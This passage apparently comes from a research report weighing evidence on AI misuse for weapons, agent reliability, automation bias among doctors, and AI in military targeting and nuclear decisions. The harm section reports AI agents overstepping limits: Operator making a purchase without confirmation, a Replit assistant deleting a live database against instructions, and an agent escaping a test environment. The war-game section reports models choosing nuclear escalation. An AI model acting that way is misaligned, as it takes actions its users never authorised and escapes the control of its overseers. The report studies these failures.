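| Hundreds of ChatGPT users | Mostly unknown | Questions about biological weapons and poisons | Unmeasured |
| Rocket builders in Yemen | Developing weapons | No | Replaced software engineers, but the test apparently failed |
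| Boko Haram | Attacks | No | Better tactics by members' own account |
| GAO investigators | Testing safeguards | No | Plans within 12 hours, with no comparison group |

The weapons were conventional in the cases where users clearly wanted to build weapons or carry out attacks. In the biological cases, nobody has established that the users wanted to attack anyone, except for the man who mentioned his parents. No case combines a terrorist group, a CBRN weapon and a measured benefit from AI.

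### What the absence of a known attack shows

None of these records describes a CBRN attack carried out with AI's help. Sceptics can fairly cite this, but it is weak evidence because such attacks would be rare even if the uplift view were right. Even 30 years without an engineered epidemic would barely distinguish Righetti's estimates from before and after a major AI advance, so the few years since chatbots appeared provide much less evidence.

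Smaller incidents are more common, so a change in their rate should be detectable sooner, but detecting it would still be slow. For the toxin that Righetti examined, the American public record contains about one incident every three years. If AI doubled that rate, the expected number over three years would rise from one to two. But even at the old rate, about a quarter of three-year periods would have two or more incidents by chance.

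Secrecy also hides failed and foiled plots, whether or not they involved AI. If each serious plot had a one-in-five chance of becoming known to outsiders, the chance that they would hear of none out of five plots would be about one in three. A deliberate outbreak might even be mistaken for a natural one.

The visible cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a wish to do harm are often not very sophisticated, while skilled people with the same aim can present their work as ordinary science. A fall in suspicious conversations on ChatGPT might mean that fewer people want such weapons, or that the serious ones have moved to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

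The absence of attacks is evidence against the most extreme claims. If 300 people a year asked chatbots about mass-casualty weapons, one in ten were serious, and AI gave each serious person a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the expected result would be three attacks a year, and a year with none would occur only about 5% of the time. At least one of those assumed numbers is probably too high.

With more cautious assumptions, the same calculation leaves the question open. If one in a hundred of the people who asked is serious, and each of those has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an attack, the expected rate is one attack in about 330 years, so the lack of attacks so far is almost no evidence for or against that estimate. Many of these people were also using models that refuse at least some dangerous requests, so their failure to carry out an attack can't show what would happen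 if the same models had no safeguards.

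## How reliable current systems are and how far people over-trust them

Researchers have tested two claims of the over-reliance view: that models make errors nobody can predict or limit, and that the people who should catch those errors often miss them. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because experimenters can give doctors wrong advice about invented patients without hurting anyone.

### What an average hides

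Two AI assistants can have the same average accuracy even if only one is predictable. Suppose that each completes, on average, 60% of the ten tasks in an office. Assistant A always completes the same six and fails at the other four, so the staff soon learn to do those four themselves. Assistant B has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt, so the staff have to check everything.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They gave each agent each task several times and calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks.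 Assistant A would score 1 and Assistant B 0.04.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on every task. One set of tasks involved web research and handling files, and the other simulated an airline's customer service. The models became much more capable over that period, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the research tasks. Even the newest models often failed a task they had completed on another run. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also change the result, although most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding.

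Recent models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. They also estimate their own accuracy better, but this doesn't necessarily help users find the errors. If a model gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, its estimate is perfectly accurate, but the user can't tell which fifth of the answers to check. On the research tasks, models had not become noticeably better at identifying their own failures, and some of the newest had become worse.

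The consistency score can fall even when a model improves. A model that always fails at a hard task is perfectly consistent. If its successor succeeds half the time, accuracy has improved but consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. Some of the inconsistency may therefore be a stage between failing at a task and mastering it, but an institution that buys the model during that stage still has an inconsistent model. Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and models looked more predictable once Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks.

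METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

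METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter, but not a 99% one, because measuring it would take many more tasks and very short ones. Safety engineers ask for much higher reliability than METR can measure. Even the loosest of the safety integrity levels described earlier allows a protective function to fail no more than one time in ten. A 50% horizon shows that a model can do impressive work, but gives almost no indication of whether anyone could leave it unsupervised. The newest models also exceed the test's range. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

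A time horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't carry over to another. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model that could handle ten-hour programming tasks would manage screen-based tasks of only 6 to 15 minutes.

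### Errors in medical advice

Medical research gives a better idea of how much harm errors might do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 100 cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice. At least three doctors, two or more of them specialists, rated the benefit and harm of each possible treatment, test or other action. Following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst.

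Every system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Commercial tools that search medical sources before answering did best. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. That share may be inflated because the strict marking counted some steps as missing when the model had only implied them. All the systems did worse when the researchers added medical details that should have made no difference.

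Models do well on familiar exam questions but less well on new cases. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 answered about 93% of a set of published dermatology questions correctly, but only 77% of questions from case reports published after its training. The newer questions also required written answers rather than multiple choice, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop. Letting the models search medical sources raised GPT-5's score on the newer questions from 77% to 80.5%, and the score of Gemma 3, a much weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%. However, search also lets a model attach a citation to a wrong answer.

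### When the advice is wrong

In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors were more likely to give up a correct answer for an AI system's wrong one when a cited source seemed to support the AI. The study had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, then showed them the AI's answers and sources and let them change their own answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

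These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't decide at random which wrong answers came with convincing sources, so those answers may have been harder to reject even without the sources. Still, the result is a reason for caution about citations, a popular remedy for AI errors. A citation helps a doctor who reads it carefully and finds that it doesn't support the answer, but misleads one who thinks it does.

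The published abstract *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given error-free recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations with deliberate, serious errors for three of the six patients. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

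Doctors who received the flawed advice, which covered three of the six patients, scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, and were 18 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. Both figures are averages over all six patients. If the whole loss came from the three with flawed advice, reasoning scores for those three fell by about 28 points.

Part of this loss reflects the help that the comparison group got from good AI advice, rather than automation bias. A group working without AI would have shown whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to below what they achieved unaided.

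Experience gives some protection against over-trust. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust later ones.

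### How often harm follows

These experiments show how people react to wrong advice, but not how often they would be misled in normal work. That also depends on how often the advice is wrong:

P(misled) = P(advice is wrong) × P(user drops a correct answer, given wrong advice)

Experimenters who want a clear result plant many errors, so the AI in their studies is wrong far more often than a good product would be. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used an AI tool that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 32 readings, they were less accurate after seeing the tool's answer, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. That is one in ten of the tool's errors and about one in 440 of all readings.

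| People | How often the AI was wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 44 doctors in Pakistan | Half the cases, in one group | Scores 14 points lower than with error-free advice |
| 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46% when it was wrong |
| 46 dermatology doctors | Roughly one question in eight | Overall accuracy rose by 12 points, but doctors gave up 17 correct answers when the AI was wrong |
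| Lung pathologists | 2.3% of readings | Accuracy lost in 0.6% of readings |

The one-in-eight figure is an estimate from the questions that three doctors rated. The table suggests that an accurate tool may do more good than harm even if its users are fairly gullible. But Wu and colleagues point out that people check a system less carefully when it is usually right, so its remaining errors are more likely to get through. Even a rare error can do great harm in some systems, such as one that warns of a missile launch.

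### Why people don't learn whom to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people lose trust in an AI assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. The last question measured how far participants still followed it.

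When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Participants seemed unable to tell from the conversations alone which assistant was helpful.

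Many professionals get little feedback, or get it late. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent to another hospital, and an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a translation was right. They loosely resemble the participants who got no feedback. But Jones and colleagues chose questions that most people found difficult, recruited undergraduates for their first experiment, and gave everyone only five conversations. Professionals know more about their subject and use the same tool for months.

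In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these details wrong. In one experiment, 17% of responses were "I don't know" without AI and 1% with it. Correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

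Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was bad, but participants didn't know it was bad. Someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right has some reason to believe it about a film. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these details right, though all the stronger models the researchers checked failed on the hardest question. The participants had no way to notice that they had moved from questions the AI could answer to ones it couldn't, and Rabanser and colleagues found the same weakness in the models.

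### Warnings, training and reviewers

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, people consulted the AI less often. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% scored by people who had the same incentive but no AI. Doctors have much stronger reasons to be right than a ten-cent stake, but the doctors in Pakistan also followed bad advice.

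That trial shows that a 20-hour course did not make doctors immune to bad advice. It does not prove that training doesn't work, as is sometimes claimed, because both groups had taken the course and nobody compared them with untrained doctors. Training may still help people get more from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a report on another randomised study, cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also learn how to use AI.

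Specific warnings have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained doctors assessed six patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the coloured ratings.

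The ratings came from three other language models, so this check on AI still relied on trusting AI. It works when the models make different mistakes. If all four share a misconception, the doctor sees a wrong answer rated as reliable, which may be worse than seeing no rating. Explanations are a less dependable remedy for over-trust. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased AI advice.

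Institutions rely most on human review of the output, and how much that review helps varies enormously. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address it properly, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, as epocrates reports. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

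Reviewers did much better with notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of such tools in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a doctor who has just spoken to a patient can recognise a wrong word, while spotting a mistake in a fluent reply may require looking up the patient's record. The same paper warns that omissions are especially hard for reviewers to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. Omissions were also the most common severe error in the test by Wu and colleagues.

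Khlaaf's argument that a human reviewer makes little practical difference therefore fits the patient messages much better than the dictated notes. Careful checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can give doctors more editing to do, which reduces the benefit the hospital bought the tool for.

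Time pressure seems to make errors worse without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. The share was the same with and without a tight time limit, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under the limit.

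### Good advice that people ignore

People can also trust AI too little, and in some studies this is the more common error. In the dermatology study, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right in 171 decisions. The doctors accepted the correction in 110 of these and rejected it in 61. They gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice only 17 times. Ignoring good advice therefore led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice did, mainly because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

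Wu and colleagues found the same problem in a randomised study of 101 American doctors, who wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some never used the tool, and those who did averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it. They often left out good recommendations it gave them. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than either their original plans or GPT-5.4's answers did.

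Earlier trials had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. AI Consilium concludes from later trials that AI improved doctors' work in 2025 and 2026, but that doctors with AI still did not reliably outperform AI alone.

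These results count against the simplest form of the over-reliance view, in which people defer to whatever a machine suggests. Doctors in these studies deferred too much in some cases and too little in others, so a campaign that only told them to trust AI less would protect some patients from bad advice but deprive others of good advice. The findings may not hold elsewhere, however. A written case gives the AI all the facts it needs, but with a frightened patient or on a battlefield, someone has to find those facts first, and an AI that outperforms doctors on written cases may do worse under those conditions.

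### Harm outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments measured answers rather than actual harm, for which the evidence is mainly individual cases, such as the Michigan fraud algorithm and the hospital sepsis tool described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues list three more recent failures. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

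None of these three failures killed anyone, and a list of well-known failures can't show how common such errors are. The three also don't all involve the same mistake. A shop owner who breaks the law because the city's chatbot said it was allowed has relied on the chatbot too much, and so has the city that put it online. In the Operator and Replit cases, by contrast, the software acted without permission, so a person whose job was to approve its suggestions would have had no chance to stop it.

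An agent that breaks out of a test and reaches outside computers belongs with the Operator and Replit cases. The immediate failure is one of control, because the system did something its developers had not authorised, whether or not anyone trusted its answers. The case also involves over-reliance if the developers assumed, without enough evidence, that the agent would obey its instructions or that the barriers around it would hold. Better warnings and more sceptical reviewers can reduce automation bias, but containing an agent requires limits on what it can access and do, such as denying it permission to delete a database.

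Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish between AI that assists a person and AI that acts alone. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch the failures. Rabanser and colleagues consider the same agent unacceptable if it works alone.

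## Reliance on AI in military and nuclear decisions

Armed forces use AI to assist people and, in some weapons, to act alone. Targeting software suggests what to attack, and an officer approves the strike. An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without anyone approving each one. AI could also help detect a missile attack or advise the leaders who control nuclear weapons. A strike on one wrong target can kill hundreds of people, and many such strikes over a long campaign can kill thousands. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions in a day. There is far less public evidence about AI in nuclear systems than about AI in targeting.

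### Choosing targets in Iran

The best-documented recent case is the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify important targets and help choose weapons to attack them.

Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. An officer can select a target, get a suggested unit and weapon, and order the attack from the same system. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for lists of particular kinds of target, such as missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports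 and produce a new list within minutes. Maven also includes Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

Officials have confirmed only part of what has been reported about the use of AI in the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" that cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that he didn't name the tools. Anthropic confirms that the Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The claim that Maven and Claude helped commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from a Washington Post report cited by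 Common Dreams.

*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that American forces made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the war, or 500 a day. If officers did choose 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they approved one every 86 seconds on average. Twenty teams sharing that work around the clock would have had just under half an hour for each target. But planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, and nobody has published the number of reviewers. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality", but the number of strikes alone can't show whether it did.

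### Deaths that nobody can yet attribute to AI

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school.

Critics suspect that AI was partly to blame. Klare cites a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, and writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime".

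Human error and over-reliance could both have contributed. An outdated map can mislead people with or without AI, so if officers working without it would have attacked the same building, AI made no difference. But if a slower process would have included checking the site again, and officers skipped that step because they trusted the list, over-reliance helped cause the deaths even though the original mistake was human. To determine which happened, investigators would have to establish how the school got onto the list, what evidence the reviewers saw and how much time they had. The accounts published in the first months of the war didn't settle any of this.

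Khlaaf gave Democracy Now! a clearer example of an AI mistake in Gaza when she discussed an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic conversations. By her account, a model confused "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list as a result. This doesn't show that anyone was wrongly killed, because a reviewer may catch such an error before an attack.

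Armed forces are known to use AI in targeting, but whether it was responsible for particular deaths has not been well established. Secrecy makes this hard to determine, because the armed force that made the mistake usually holds the evidence.

### What the 50% figure measures

Khlaaf's figure of about 50% accuracy describes generative AI in general, and she cited no experiment as its source. She gave it in a comment on the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI, so readers could easily mistake it for a measurement of targeting software.

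In a PBS interview, she gave a separate figure for Maven, saying that an investigation two years earlier had found accuracy as low as 30% in some situations. Claude was probably not yet part of Maven at that time, so the figure more likely describes the older image-recognition software, and only under its worst conditions.

Whether 50% accuracy is good depends on the task. It is no better than chance for deciding whether a truck is military or civilian, but it is good for identifying the model of truck from a hundred possibilities. A commander needs to know at least two error rates: how often the software marks a civilian site as a target, and how often it misses a real one. Khlaaf's broader argument doesn't depend on the 50% figure. An army that hasn't measured these error rates under realistic conditions has no good reason to trust the software, whatever they turn out to be.

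### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US military has defined a person as "in the loop" if they must select and authorise each target. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it, and a fully automated weapon has nobody in either role. A person on the loop can prevent a mistaken attack only if they notice the mistake in time. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft because of false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

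In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute over fully automated weapons. Amodei explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei did cite unreliability, but only in objecting to fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the safeguards they would need don't exist. He did not object to such weapons in principle, since he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance was about civil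 liberties, and would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. He gave the same two reasons in a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie.

According to Anthropic, the department insisted that its suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to force the company to remove the restrictions under the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Klare reports that by May the military had barred Anthropic and turned to other companies, including OpenAI. Anthropic said it would go to court.

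The department's position is defensible because elected governments, unlike suppliers, are accountable for how their armies fight. Amodei largely accepts this division of roles. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its product fails, and refusing to sell it for a use it can't safely perform is ordinary engineering practice.

Khlaaf considers the dispute a distraction from her objection to using such models for targeting at all. She adds that Anthropic had itself proposed work on autonomous drone swarms. Amodei's statement doesn't specify how low a model's error rate must be before it can select targets, or even recommend them. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model didn't settle how reliable the model must be.

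### The false alarm of 1983

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system called Oko indicated that American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, warns that nuclear war could easily have followed if he had trusted the system. Oko did not use machine learning, but the case shows how a sceptical person can catch an automated system's error.

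Petrov's doubt was reasonable because real attacks are much rarer than faults. The table uses invented numbers to show how much an alarm should raise an officer's confidence that an attack is real. In each case the system detects 99% of real attacks.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that night | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 1 in a million | 1 night in 1,000 | About 0.1% |
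| Quiet night, better system | 1 in a million | 1 night in 100,000 | About 9% |
| Severe crisis, original system | 1 in 100 | 1 night in 1,000 | About 91% |

Even if the system became a hundred times less prone to false alarms, an alarm on a quiet night would still be about ten times as likely to be false as real. But an officer who has rarely seen the improved system make a mistake will find it harder to doubt. A false alarm would be most dangerous in a severe crisis, because believing an alarm would usually be correct then. An officer also needs an independent way to judge how likely an attack is. If the same AI system both raises the alarm and assesses the enemy's intentions, one error could corrupt both.

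Petrov's decision is a single case, so it can't establish how reliably officers or their superiors catch such errors. Another officer might have reported an attack, and his superiors might then have doubted the report.

Machine learning would add problems that Oko did not have. Developers would have to train a detector on simulated attacks because almost no real ones exist, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. If the detector performed well for years, a government might also reduce the number of watch officers.

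AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war even if it made no mistakes. Governments feel less pressure to strike first if they believe enough of their weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. If AI helped an enemy track their submarines and mobile missile launchers accurately, they might lose that confidence and prepare to launch at the first warning. AI that speeds up conventional war could have the same effect by making leaders fear they will have no time to decide. Better accuracy would not solve either problem, so neither is a case of over-reliance, though both would leave less time to notice a false alarm.

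There is little public evidence of how far military and nuclear decisions rely on AI. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes AI's integration into nuclear and related systems as rapid. The Texas National Security Review article says it is too early for evidence about the effects. Parts of nuclear command have been automatic since the 1960s, so an "automated" system doesn't necessarily use modern AI.

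### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements, which vary in scope.

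In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise covers the work leading up to a launch order, which could include early warning, as well as the order itself. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed human control only over the decision itself. India's statement of February 2026 is similarly narrow. The Trump administration repeated the broader American wording in May 2026.

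Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. The nuclear powers have no agreed rules on using AI in nuclear operations, and the largest of them are not negotiating over how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

These promises are useful because they would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they would do much less to prevent over-reliance. Petrov was a human in the loop, but an officer who believed the alarm and passed it on would have been one too. A president who had six minutes to consider an AI-generated assessment and approved its recommendation would also have kept the promise. To tell whether human control works, an armed force would have to give its officers false alarms in realistic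 exercises and count how many they catch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends similar tests of how people and machines perform together in military and nuclear-related systems.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe AI advising a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested language models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, simulated eight fictional countries interacting over 14 days. In each run, one language model controlled all eight countries and chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes from a peaceful start, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The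 models are now long out of date, and one had not gone through the training that makes commercial chatbots safer.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more elaborate game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

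At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne counts each move as it stood after any accident, so a few of these uses may have been unintended. Three moves ended in full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose this outcome once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to it. When losing, the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

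GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight in games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how often it used nuclear weapons in the others.

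Marcus cited the 95% result to support his warning against putting unreliable AI into weapons without human control. The result supports him less directly than he suggests, because the models mostly did not misread or invent facts. They pursued victory in a game where victory was the aim, the countries were fictional, and some of the instructions said that the opportunity might never return. No human players faced the same scenarios, so the study can't show whether people would have been more careful. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The 95% figure describes how these models behaved in these games, not how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use to a real president.

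### Different questions, different answers

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and threatening to use them in between 8% and 22%.

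Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because one study counted individual answers and the other counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn, or roughly 31 per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably reflects different models and the pressure that builds up when two opponents keep responding to each other, which a real crisis would have but a single question can't reproduce.

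For anyone who might rely on such advice, inconsistency may matter more than the average recommendation. When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An adviser who asked once would get a definite recommendation, with no sign that asking again might reverse it. Consistency alone isn't enough to justify relying on a model, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

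The advice also depended on the country. Averaged over the eight models, 31% of the answers for North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries' nuclear doctrines differ and some deliberately threaten early use. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by up to eight percentage points. An official who described a crisis in more alarming terms might therefore get more alarming advice and then treat it as independent confirmation.

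This study had no human comparison group either, but Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That is some reason to worry about the models' advice, though it concerns older models and a different decision.

### Could AI prevent mistakes?

People make deadly errors even without AI, particularly when tired, frightened or badly trained. The Minab strike may be an example. If the cause was an outdated map, software that compared old maps with recent satellite images might have detected the school. Robert Work's argument that AI could reduce civilian deaths by preventing mistaken identification would apply to such a case. But software can help only if someone gives it current images and sets it to detect civilians as well as targets.

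Similarly, a nuclear warning system that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to check for a false alarm before they had to respond. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees further benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, provided that governments put avoiding catastrophe first and preserve human judgement. A maintenance tool can be far less reliable than a missile detector, because its mistakes may only waste an engineer's time.

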